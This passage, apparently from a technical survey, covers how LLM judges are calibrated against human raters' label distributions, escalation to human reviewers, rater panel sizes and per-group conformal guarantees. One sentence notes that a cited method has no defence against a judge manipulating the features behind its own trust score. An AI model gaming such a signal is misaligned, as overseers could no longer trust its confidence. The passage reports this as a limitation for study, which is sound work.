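With a second rating per item, you can measure how far the judge's predicted shares are from the raters' shares on average. Two raters agree on an item with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, and subtracting their disagreement rate from the judge's average Brier score gives the average squared distance between the predicted and actual shares. With the 82% agreement used throughout, rater disagreement contributes 0.18 to the score. If a binary judge has an average Brier score of 0.25, that leaves 0.07, so its predicted shares are typically off by about 19 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.07/2}$).

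With $m$ ratings per item, the developer can build an empirical soft label $\hat p$ from the observed shares. Its expected squared distance from the pool's distribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k (\hat p_k - p_k)^2\Big] = \frac{1-\sum_k p_k^2}{m}.$$

For a 60/40 split and five raters, the sampling error is $0.48/5 = 0.096$, and the observed share for A has a standard deviation of 22 points. A judge that wrongly predicts 70/30 has a squared distance of only 0.02 from the true split. Five ratings on one item are therefore too few to distinguish this judge from a perfect one, but five ratings on each of a few hundred items would usually be enough. With 100 raters, the sampling error falls to 0.0048.

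A perfect judge's average squared distance from five-rater soft labels is therefore well above zero. The developer can remove this excess on average by subtracting $(1-\sum_k \hat p_k^2)/(m-1)$ from each item's squared distance.

### Judges that predict how people split

*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as judges that predict the distribution of human labels. A judge's prediction is the set of probabilities it gives the possible answers at the token where it states its verdict, and training brings these close to the observed shares of human labels. The data cover four tasks: sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI, with five annotators per pair; about 5,100 sets of ratings of news summaries from SummEval; and comparisons of chatbot responses from MT-Bench, some of which have only one human label.

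Their loss is a weighted sum,

$$\alpha_w\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p \,\|\, q) + (1-\alpha_w)\, \mathrm{CE}(q, r),$$

where the second term is the log loss on $r$, the most frequent human label, which they add to make training more stable. They also train against the worst case. At each step, they look for the distribution near $\hat p$ that gives the largest KL divergence and update the judge on that one, so that it doesn't fit the accidents of a small panel too closely.

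They measure each judge's KL divergence from the observed human shares and its accuracy against the most frequent label. They report that, on both measures, the trained judges outperform closed-source models and the same models trained on single labels. KL divergence is fair for this comparison even with few raters, because its expected value is lowest when a judge predicts the pool's true shares, although it won't be zero.

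Without the worst-case step, the prediction that minimizes the loss is a mixture, $\alpha_w \hat p + (1-\alpha_w) r$, rather than the label distribution $\hat p$ alone. With $\alpha_w = 0.8$, one of the values tried, the loss trains the judge to report 68% on an item with observed shares of 60/40. The worst-case step also covers only part of the uncertainty that comes from having five raters. The largest perturbation tried has a Euclidean length of 0.25. If the pool splits 60/40, the observed shares fall within that distance of the true ones only when exactly three of the five raters choose A, which happens 35% of the time.

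Even without special training, a judge has a probability distribution over its possible verdicts. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether this distribution is more useful than the most likely verdict. For example, when a judge scored a response from 1 to 9, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. Across four judges, two benchmarks and several question formats, the average predicted human preferences more accurately than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

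One study measured accuracy on MT-Bench only for the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons where the human votes were unanimous. For the full set, it computed the squared error between the judge's preference and the average human vote. When the judge scored each response separately, using its average score instead of its most likely score lowered this error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this gain is automatic, because comparing each response's most likely score can only produce a win, a tie or a loss, none of which can express a 60/40 split.

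Asking the judge to reason before its verdict narrowed the distribution. When GPT-4o scored MT-Bench responses separately, the average standard deviation was 0.116 without reasoning and 0.041 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's final probabilities mostly reflect the one line of reasoning it has produced, so it may appear certain about items on which people disagree. But a wide distribution isn't evidence of human disagreement either, because a judge can also be uncertain about an item on which people all agree.

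A developer can also ask the judge to estimate the split directly. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, predict how annotators had voted on 3,113 ChaosNLI items. He compared the predictions with half of each item's 100 labels, measuring error by Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance. The model's error was about three times the average distance between the two halves, which was 0.158. A perfect judge's expected error would be lower, about $0.158/\sqrt{2} = 0.11$, because only one of the two distributions would contain sampling error. The model's error was therefore roughly four times a perfect judge's.

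The judge was off by about 0.24 in total variation distance, close to the 0.22 and 0.26 that Baan and colleagues measured for RoBERTa. The comparison is rough because Lail used more items, a single prompt design and a model that wasn't fine-tuned for the task. Still, in the roughly seven years since RoBERTa's release in 2019, language models' default predictions of human disagreement don't seem to have improved much.

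The judge's stated confidence averaged above 90 on a scale of 100 and didn't track these errors from item to item. In a second experiment, Lail asked the judge to predict the outcomes of 100 rolls of weighted three-sided dice. When the judge had no information about a die, its stated confidence averaged 91. When Lail told it only that the die was weighted, the average fell to 0.4, although the actual errors were almost the same (0.53 and 0.54).

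Lail describes LeWiDi-2025, the third edition of a shared task on learning with disagreements, as standardising evaluation against the pool's label distribution, and cites it for the use of Manhattan distance with categorical soft labels. As this distance is a multiple of DistCE, it also rewards overconfidence when an item has few raters. Squared error or the KL divergence from the human shares would be safer with small panels. (For a guarantee about a predicted distribution, a developer would still need one of the conformal regions from the previous section.)

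### When a rater finds both answers reasonable

Even a perfect estimate of how people vote can misrepresent what they think, because most rating tasks force raters to choose one answer when they may find several reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such items in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of their paper on missing gold labels. The alternative to a forced choice is to ask each rater for a response set, which contains every answer they find reasonable.

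In the preprint, Guerdan and colleagues break down the forced choices on an item as

$$O = F\,(E\,\theta^*).$$

The vector $\theta^*$ contains the share of raters who would give each response set after careful thought. The matrix $E$ holds the probabilities that a slip turns one set into another, and $F$ holds the probabilities that a rater with a given set picks each answer when forced to choose. A normal dataset contains only $O$, the resulting shares of forced choices. In this model, slips and picking habits can vary between items but not between raters.

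Two groups of raters can hold different views and still cast the same votes, even if no one votes by mistake. In the second group below, raters who find both answers reasonable choose by coin toss.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Find only Yes reasonable | 60% | 40% |
| Find only No reasonable | 40% | 20% |
| Find both reasonable | 0% | 40% |
| Choose Yes when forced | 60% | 60% |
| Accept Yes as reasonable | 60% | 80% |

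A judge that reports 60% for Yes is perfectly calibrated to both groups' forced choices, but its verdict is unacceptable to 40% of the first group and only 20% of the second.

Calibrating to raters' forced choices rather than to the share who consider a label reasonable can change which judge a developer selects. Suppose that 40% of raters label an output toxic when forced to choose, and that 30% of the others would also have accepted "toxic". Then $0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 58\%$ of raters consider the label reasonable, so a filter with a 50% cutoff should suppress the output. Judge 1 answers "toxic" in 40% of runs and never accepts both answers. It matches the forced choices exactly, but it allows the output because 40% is below the cutoff. Judge 2 answers "toxic" in only 30% of runs but would also accept that label in half of the others, which gives $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 65\%$. It correctly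 suppresses the output, although it matches the forced choices less closely.

The published paper compares nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. When used to filter outputs or estimate how common a property is, the judges that did best on standard forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets. The paper's preferred measure is the mean squared error between how often each answer appears in the judge's response sets and how often it appears in people's.

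In the preprint, Guerdan and colleagues collected response sets from the models and found that models differ widely in how they choose when both answers seem reasonable. When models judged the fluency of summaries, the probability that a model that had picked the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. The researchers had only forced choices from people, so they assumed a range of values for this probability based on the models' results. The size of the advantage over the standard measures therefore depends on an assumption about human raters that the experiments didn't test. If people rarely find both answers reasonable, the advantage is much smaller.

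Among the forced-choice measures, the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ of the judge's distribution from the human one did best. It was nearly as good as the response-set measure until the assumed human probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The reverse, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, did worse. On summary fluency, it ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above the less biased Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and selecting GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs. One likely reason is sampling error, since the reverse divergence becomes infinite whenever the judge gives probability to a label that none of the few raters chose.

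A developer can avoid part of the problem by adding a clearly defined "Maybe" or "Tie" option. If forced-choice ratings have already been collected, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for a small subset of items and using them to estimate $F$. In their simulations, 100 paired ratings gave results close to those from complete response sets.

The guarantees in the earlier sections would also work with response sets. The developer would draw one rater per item and count a disagreement only if the verdict is outside that rater's response set. The binomial test then works as before, and the certificate would bound how often a random rater finds an accepted verdict unreasonable. This is a weaker claim than agreement with the rater's choice, but for many uses it is probably closer to what the developer wants to know.

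### Why good calibration doesn't bound the disagreement risk

If a judge were exactly calibrated at every confidence level, no separate certificate would be necessary. Its disagreement risk at threshold $\lambda$ would be one minus the average confidence of the accepted verdicts, and so at most $1-\lambda$. A low ECE promises much less, because it averages over all items, while the disagreement risk concerns only the accepted ones. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of items with an average confidence of $\bar c$, and the threshold lies on the boundary between two bins, then

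$$R(\lambda) \;\leq\; 1 - \bar c + \frac{\mathrm{ECE}}{s}.$$

Suppose a judge has an ECE of 0.03, as low as RoBERTa's after temperature scaling, and accepts 10% of items with an average confidence of 95%. The upper bound on its disagreement risk for accepted items is $0.05 + 0.30 = 35\%$. The judge reaches this bound if it matches the reference label on only 65% of the accepted items and is perfectly calibrated on the items it does not accept.

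Errors can also cancel within a bin. If half of the verdicts in the top bin have 82% confidence and match the label 95% of the time, while the other half have 98% confidence and match it 85% of the time, average confidence and average agreement are both 90%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. A threshold of 95% would accept only the second half, with a disagreement risk of 15%. Also, a developer can only estimate ECE from a sample, and the estimate gives no guarantee for new items.

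Calibrating a judge's confidence to one human target, such as the majority label, doesn't calibrate it to another, such as an individual rater's label, because a judge can match the majority far more often than it matches individual raters.

The binomial test avoids these problems because it counts disagreements among accepted items and needs no calibration. The choice of target still affects how many verdicts the judge can accept, because it changes which items are accepted first. For example, the judge might have a 99% chance of picking the majority label on an item that splits raters 60/40, and an 85% chance on one that splits them 98/2. The first item is safer to accept if the goal is agreement with the majority. But the second is safer if the goal is agreement with a random rater, because the judge has about an 84% chance of agreeing with that rater on the second item and 60% on the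 first. A developer who wants to certify agreement with individual raters but ranks items by confidence about the majority would still get a valid certificate, but it would probably cover fewer items because the search would have to accept divisive ones early.

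## What happens to the items the judge hands back to people?

The guarantees in the earlier sections cover only the verdicts the judge accepts. Users also get answers on the other items, and the quality of those answers depends on the people who give them.

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of items and matches the pool's majority on 90% of these. The developer sends every other item to one rater, who matches the majority 75% of the time. Overall agreement is then

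$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 84\%.$$

If three independent raters of this kind vote on each escalated item, their vote matches the majority 84.4% of the time, and overall agreement rises to about 88%. Reaching 90% overall takes seven raters per escalated item, since five fall just short. The developer can get the same result as with three raters by asking two people first and a third only if they disagree, which takes about 2.4 ratings per escalated item instead of 3.

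For binary labels, 88% is the best case because it assumes that the rater pool splits 75/25 on every escalated item. Raters might instead be unanimous on half of the escalated items and almost evenly split on the other half. One rater would still match the majority 75% of the time, but three would do hardly better, so the total would stay near 84%.

Escalation can even lower agreement. If the judge's own verdicts on the escalated items would have matched the majority 80% of the time, accepting all its verdicts would have given 86% agreement, two points more than sending those items to one rater. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) avoids this with a rule from research on deferral, which hands an item to a person only if the judge's confidence is below the accuracy expected of that person.

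### Systems that count the human answer as correct

Many escalation methods assume that people get the escalated items right. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026, most of whom work at the company Zefr) trains a small model to predict when a language model's content-moderation decision is wrong. It escalates a decision when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. The paper sets the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a missed error and assumes that the reviewer catches every error. A review is then worthwhile if the language model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. If reviewers are wrong a quarter of the time, the break-even point rises to 89%. The paper's cost formula also adds a cost for missed errors and subtracts one for caught errors, which counts the benefit of a review twice and lowers the break-even point from 64% to 32%.

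Human reviewers make mistakes on such items. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a person and a language model decided which permissions an AI agent should have and disagreed on 20 of 60 records. A second review found the person wrong in ten of these cases and the model wrong in eight, with two ambiguous. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to accept the human label automatically.

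Reviewers may also copy the judge's verdict. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* cites an experiment in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Hiding the judge's verdict and reasoning makes the reviewer's own verdict more independent.

A guarantee for the whole dataset can rest on the same assumption. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method in which an AI model labels the items on which its uncertainty is low and experts label the rest. The method estimates the uncertainty threshold from expert labels on a random sample, and guarantees with high probability that the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset stays below a chosen limit. It counts the model's errors as a share of all items, so accepting more of the model's labels can never lower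 the error. The method can therefore search all thresholds without correcting for multiple tests.

In the example above, the judge is wrong on 10% of the 60% of items where its verdict is accepted, or 6% of the dataset. The method counts expert labels as correct, so it would give an accuracy of 94%, although the finished labels match the pool's majority on only 84% of items. Because the method limits errors as a share of all items, a 10% limit would allow one in six accepted verdicts to be wrong here. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) contrasts this approach with Conformal Labeling, which limits the expected share of errors among the AI labels it selects.

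To get a guarantee that includes human error, the developer needs a separate estimate of how often the escalation process matches the target. If the judge's disagreement risk is $R$, the acceptance rate is $s$, and people match the target on a share $g$ of escalated items, overall disagreement is

$$sR + (1-s)(1-g).$$

The developer can estimate $g$ by giving a random sample of escalated items to a larger panel. But the escalated items can't replace the calibration set, because the judge had low confidence on them. To check whether accepted verdicts still match human labels, the developer needs a random sample of accepted items.

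### Two reasons for low confidence

A judge may give A and B equal probability because it can't predict how people would vote, or because it correctly predicts that they would split evenly. In the first case, a few human labels can show that nearly everyone prefers A. In the second, the next label is equally likely to favor A or B, so the developer pays for it without learning much.

Part of a judge's uncertainty comes from real disagreement among people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that language models agreed with a human coder much less often on texts that divided the other coders. The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain about questions on court opinions when human annotators agreed less. For most models, the most common mismatch was that an annotator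 picked a side while the model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say". A system that escalates its least confident verdicts will therefore send people many items they disagree on.

Lail, who works at the company Composo AI, proposed a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in September 2026. His model starts from the judge's predicted label distribution $\hat q$ and treats the pool's true distribution $p$ as unknown. It represents the possible values of $p$ with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over shares that sum to 1:

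$$p \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\lambda \hat q), \qquad p \mid c \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\lambda \hat q + c).$$

Here $c$ holds the number of human labels of each kind collected so far, and $\lambda$ is the number of labels the judge's prediction counts as. If the judge predicts 80/20 and $\lambda = 5$, the prediction counts as four labels for A and one for B. Two human labels for B bring the totals to four for A and three for B, so the estimated split becomes 57/43.

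A regression sets $\lambda$ for each item from features such as the number of labels collected, the judge's stated confidence and the item's similarity to labelled items. It uses ordinary human labels to estimate how closely the judge's predictions tend to match people's.

If $m$ is the estimated split and $y$ the next human label, total uncertainty divides into two parts:

$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p) \mid c] + I(y; p \mid c).$$

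The first part is the entropy that the raters' labels are expected to have even if the split were known, which Lail calls aleatoric uncertainty. (It includes slips as well as differences of opinion.) The second, epistemic uncertainty, is the amount that the next label is expected to reveal about the split. This is the remaining ignorance that more labels can reduce. For three binary items with $\lambda = 5$, the formulas give:

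| Judge's prediction | Human labels so far | Total | Expected disagreement | Remaining ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | None | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 50/50 | Five for A, five for B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 80/20 | None | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

A system that ranks items by total uncertainty would request another label for the second item before the third, although a label for the third would probably be more informative. Ranking by total uncertainty and ranking by how informative another label would be would nearly agree if all items had the same trust and the same number of labels. The distinction matters when some items have more evidence than others.

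### Tests with dice and with human raters

Lail first tested the model on the weighted dice from the previous section, whose true probabilities he knew. He gave the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, descriptions of 500 dice that ranged from uninformative to detailed, and used between zero and ten rolls of each die as labels. The entropy of a die's true probabilities stood in for disagreement between raters.

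Each estimate correlated more strongly with its own target than with the other's. Estimated disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with true disagreement and −0.12 with the error in the estimated probabilities. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.08 with true disagreement and 0.66 with that error. As the model received more rolls, ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true 0.892.

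This was a favourable test, because Lail gave the regression a label for the level of detail in each description, and that level largely determined how reliable the judge was. Developers usually don't have such a label. Total uncertainty also did fairly well, because the judge predicted equal probabilities when it had no information. Its correlation with the error was 0.57.

In the second experiment, on the 3,113 ChaosNLI items, Lail kept half of each item's labels for measuring error and drew both the fitting labels and the purchased labels from the rest. Each item started with zero to ten labels, and each rule chose a tenth of the items to receive more. The table shows how much each rule reduced the total error of the estimated label distributions, measured by Manhattan distance.

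| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most remaining ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Highest entropy after adding the human labels | 6.9 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by the entropy of the judge's prediction, the standard measure of total uncertainty in this comparison. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well, with a difference of 0.7 units and a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1. This happened because the regression gave the judge almost the same weight on every item, equivalent to about five labels, so the ignorance ranking mostly followed the label counts. The experiment didn't test whether the model can identify items on which a judge's ignorance is unusually high.

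Escalating low-confidence items was no better than choosing at random, which may be the more useful result. It is a warning for developers who want labels so they can learn how people split. Confidence may still help in deciding which verdicts to accept, because a verdict on a divided item matches individual raters poorly even when the judge predicts the split well.

The comparison that produced 15.0 was also exploratory. Lail had planned to test a related score, the expected reduction in squared error from one more label. That score removed 12.7 units, and the interval for its advantage over entropy included zero. Both experiments used one judge and one prompt design, and the intervals don't account for uncertainty about new items. Lail notes that the method has no defence against a judge that manipulates the features behind its trust score. A stronger test would need a dataset with many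 labels per item and enough variation in how familiar the items are to the judge, and Lail knows of no public one.

### More items or more raters per item?

A developer with money for 1,000 ratings can label 1,000 items once or 200 items five times. Let $N$ be the number of items and $K$ the number of raters per item. Suppose the developer wants to estimate how often the judge disagrees with a random rater. If the true rate of disagreement varies between items with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and ratings of the same item vary with average variance $\sigma_w^2$, the variance of the estimate is

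$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/K}{N} = \frac{K\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{NK}.$$

With $NK$ fixed, this is smallest at $K=1$, so rating a new item helps more than rating an old one again. Using more raters per item can be better when items are expensive to produce, for example because an AI agent has to work for hours on each one. If an item costs $r$ times as much as a rating, the best number of raters per item is about $\sqrt{r\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2}$. Raters unanimously supported the earlier judge on 80% of items and were evenly split on the rest. For that judge, the formula gives two or three raters per item when an item costs as much as five ratings.

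*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that system rankings were consistently more stable when raters scored each of $n$ documents once than when they scored half as many documents twice.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the trade-off with simulations fitted to real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related posts. They drew labels for a group of raters and for two models, one that matched the raters' distribution and one slightly corrupted. Then they looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to reliably detect which model was better. When they scored the models by agreement with the most common label, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five real datasets. When they scored them by total variation distance from the raters' shares, the best number ranged from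 40 to 240.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the work, Korn and Welty (2026) advise developers to add more items if they care about the majority vote and more raters if they care about the range of opinion. They also say reliable results often need more than ten raters per item. This advice needs two qualifications.

The first concerns very large panels. The smallest budget that worked for total variation on the toxicity data was 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item, which covers only about eight comments. On one of the job datasets, it was 250 ratings with 240 raters per item, which covers a single post. This can work in a simulation where the worse model has the same kind of fault everywhere, but a real judge may do well on eight comments and badly on others. Total variation also favours large panels because it is misleading with few ratings per item (see the section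 on calibration). Even so, in one simulation with 2,500 ratings, it identified the better model in 86% of runs with one rater per item and 87% with 250. A developer who compares judges by Brier score or log loss can use single ratings and cover many more items.

The second qualification is that single ratings aren't enough to establish that a judge matches the pool's majority 90% of the time, because adding items doesn't make a single rater any less likely to be in the minority. The developer needs larger panels for that, at least for the divided items. Single ratings may still be enough to find which of two judges matches the majority more often, because the same rating noise affects both.

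Finding out which items divide people takes even more raters. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained small language models on ChaosNLI with between 3 and 100 labels per item. With about ten labels per item, the models achieved 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in matching the share of people who chose each answer. Their ability to rank items by how much people disagreed leveled off only at 20 to 50 labels. But Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the experiment measures the value of extra ratings without testing whether the money would be better spent on new items.

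The first few extra ratings are the most valuable. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) predicted one annotator's label for the emotion in a line of dialogue from other annotators' labels for the same line. On three datasets, revealing a second label reduced the log loss by about a third as much as revealing the first.

These calculations are too optimistic if the same people rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the simulations while tracking individual raters. In the toxicity data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed to compare models by accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Hiring more people to rate fewer items each would reduce the problem without increasing the number of ratings.

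A developer can let the number of raters vary by item. One strategy in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) keeps adding labels to an item until confidence in the combined label passes a threshold or the item reaches a maximum number of labels. Without the maximum, the system might keep requesting labels indefinitely if raters are evenly divided on an item. The developer has to decide what the system should return for items that reach the maximum while still below the threshold.

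### What to return for a contested item

A vote is appropriate if the system needs a single decision, such as whether to remove a comment, but the result can depend on who happened to vote. If the pool of raters splits 60/40, a panel of three picks the minority's answer 35% of the time, and even a panel of 25 does so 15% of the time. A platform could instead use a fixed default for close votes, such as leaving the comment up, which would at least treat similar cases alike.

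If the user can act on the extent of disagreement, the system can report how the raters split. With 25 raters drawn from a pool split 60/40, the observed share has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the report should include a range. Lail's model could provide one by combining the judge's prediction with the human labels, if the trust score is accurate. A reported split neither matches nor mismatches the majority label, so the developer should state how many items received one and whether the overall agreement rate excludes them.

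Some items need a clearer rule. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a study of image annotation, found that adding raters improved consensus sharply at first but much less beyond six to eight. Consensus stayed low when sizeable groups of raters followed opposing conventions. Collecting more votes only shows the relative size of such groups, so the developer has to choose one convention or accept both.

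Bachar and colleagues try to identify these cases automatically. Their model can answer yes or no, or flag an item because the evidence is insufficient or the policy doesn't settle it. Items with insufficient evidence go to senior reviewers, and gaps in the policy prompt new guidelines. The flags come from the model itself, so people should check a sample before relying on them. Asking a few raters to explain their choices can also show whether they interpreted the rule differently, lacked information, or understood the case the same way and still disagreed. A new rule won't resolve the last kind of disagreement unless it deliberately favors one view.

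Changing the rule also changes the reference label, so the existing certificate doesn't apply to the new target. The developer has to relabel the affected calibration items, or a fresh random sample, and set the threshold again.

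## Which people does the guarantee speak for?

Suppose 80% of a rater pool belongs to group A and 20% to group B. If a judge's accepted verdicts match a random member of A 98% of the time and a random member of B 58% of the time, its agreement with a random rater is

$$0.8 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.58 = 90\%.$$

The judge meets a 90% single-rater target, yet members of group B disagree with 42% of its accepted verdicts. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the pool, an overall disagreement risk of $\alpha$ allows a risk of up to $\alpha/w$ within that group. For example, when $\alpha = 10\%$, a group that makes up a fifth of the pool can have a risk of up to 50%. Under the majority target, group B's ratings can have no effect on the label, because the majority label is A's label whenever A is unanimous.

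### A certificate for each group

Group-conditional coverage is a stronger conformal guarantee that addresses this problem. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) defines it as $P\{Y \in C(X) \mid G(X)\} \geq 1-\alpha$, where the group $G(X)$ is a property of the item, such as its topic. To apply the guarantee to groups of raters, the developer has to treat each pair of an item and a rater as one unit.

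The single-rater procedure from the section on split labels can then be run once for A and once for B, with each item's rater drawn from that group. This gives two thresholds. If both searches use the same list of thresholds, the higher one is valid for both groups, because each search accepted it on the way down. Running each search at $\delta/2$ keeps the total failure probability to at most $\delta$.

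The main difficulty is getting enough labels. One random rating on each of 500 items yields about 100 ratings from group B. If the judge accepts 60% of items, 60 of those ratings remain, and at $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$ the test allows 2 disagreements, a rate of 3.3%. To get 200 accepted items per group, the developer needs members of each group to label about 333 items, which can be the same items for every group. With 200 accepted items per group, testing two groups lowers the limit for each from 14 disagreements to 12, and testing four lowers it to 11.

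Theoretical bounds are also weaker for small groups. In *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), the largest shortfall the bound allows in a group's coverage is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. With two groups and 500 calibration items, the simplest version of the bound guarantees no coverage for a group with a 20% share. The paper derives sharper bounds and cites a randomised procedure by Gibbs and colleagues that gives every group exactly $1-\alpha$ coverage on average.

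Sometimes one threshold is enough. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proves that a group's coverage stays near the target if its scores are distributed much like everyone's. But *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that, in predictions about Alzheimer's disease, pooled calibration gave too little coverage to 44% of high-risk patient subgroups. Calibrating by subgroup fixed this, usually with only slightly wider intervals. Developers can't keep refining the groups down to single items, though, because an exact guarantee for each input is impossible with finite data and without strong assumptions, according to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026).

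### When groups want opposite verdicts

If group A wants a comment kept and group B wants it removed, any single verdict contradicts one of them. When groups are split internally and there are only two possible labels, the shares of A and B that disagree with the verdict add up to at least the gap between the shares that favour a given label. Both groups can therefore meet a 10% limit on disagreement only if that gap averages at most 20 percentage points over the accepted items.

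The judge from the opening example might have accepted 1,000 items, with each group unanimous on every item. On 400 items the groups want opposite verdicts, and the judge always sides with A. On the other 600 the groups agree, and the judge contradicts both on 20. To reduce its disagreement with B to 10%, the judge could keep only 44 of the 400 contested items, for a total of 644 accepted items. If it matched each group on half of the contested items, it could keep 100 of them and accept 700 items in total.

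Giving each group its own verdict avoids the conflict when a verdict affects only one user, such as the choice of tone for that person. It doesn't help a platform that has to keep or remove a comment for everyone. For such cases, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose in *Jury Learning* that the developer decide openly whose views count, by allocating jury seats to raters with chosen characteristics. The system repeatedly samples raters to fill those seats, predicts each juror's decision and combines the predictions into one verdict. Because the jurors' votes are only predictions, the developer would still need labels from real people in the same proportions to certify the verdict.

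### How much does a rater's background matter?

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They aimed for equal numbers across age and ethnic groups. Each rater answered 16 safety questions per conversation, and a single "Yes" meant that the rater judged the conversation unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104.

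*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed these ratings together with those of 990 more conversations. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. 70% of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. Either verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", therefore contradicts most of the raters in one of the two groups.

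They chose this conversation as an illustration, and most differences between groups are less clear. Across all the data, ethnicity alone had no clear effect for most groups after controlling for gender, age and education. Ethnicity and gender together mattered more. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, and East Asian women were less likely than White men to call one unsafe.

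Background explains little of the total variation. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts to an AI system from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. (Homan and colleagues report that their predictors explain 28% to 30%, but these include the phase of data collection, and both the raters and some of the conversations changed between phases.)

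Much of the remaining disagreement comes from stable differences between individuals. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of 50 others. Its predictions were off by 19.5 points on average, compared with 25.6 when it got the whole group's average ratings instead.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including DICES. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, but giving it an anonymous ID number for the rater improved them much more. For raters who were not in the training data, adding demographics to the text barely improved predictions. The model seems to have used unusual combinations of traits to identify particular people.

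Small average effects can hide large differences on certain items. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) studied harmful-language ratings of online comments. In two datasets, no rater characteristic had a clear effect of its own once the model gave each rater a separate baseline. But in one of them, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) found larger differences between groups in which chatbots people prefer. Its 23,404 British and American participants talked to two anonymous models at once and chose the better one. Out of 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among the youngest British participants and tenth among the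 oldest. However, participants chose their own topics, so older people may have asked different questions, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that the strongest predictor of how often three LLM judges agreed with raters was how much the raters disagreed about the text. Demographic differences had less influence.

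Certificates for demographic groups are therefore useful when a group has a particular stake in the content, but they don't account for most of the disagreement between people. Attitudes may define more useful groups. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with a favourable view of AI left more of its labelling errors uncorrected. A developer could also group raters by how they labelled a separate set of items, since using the calibration labels to form the groups would invalidate the test.

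### Biases that the whole pool shares

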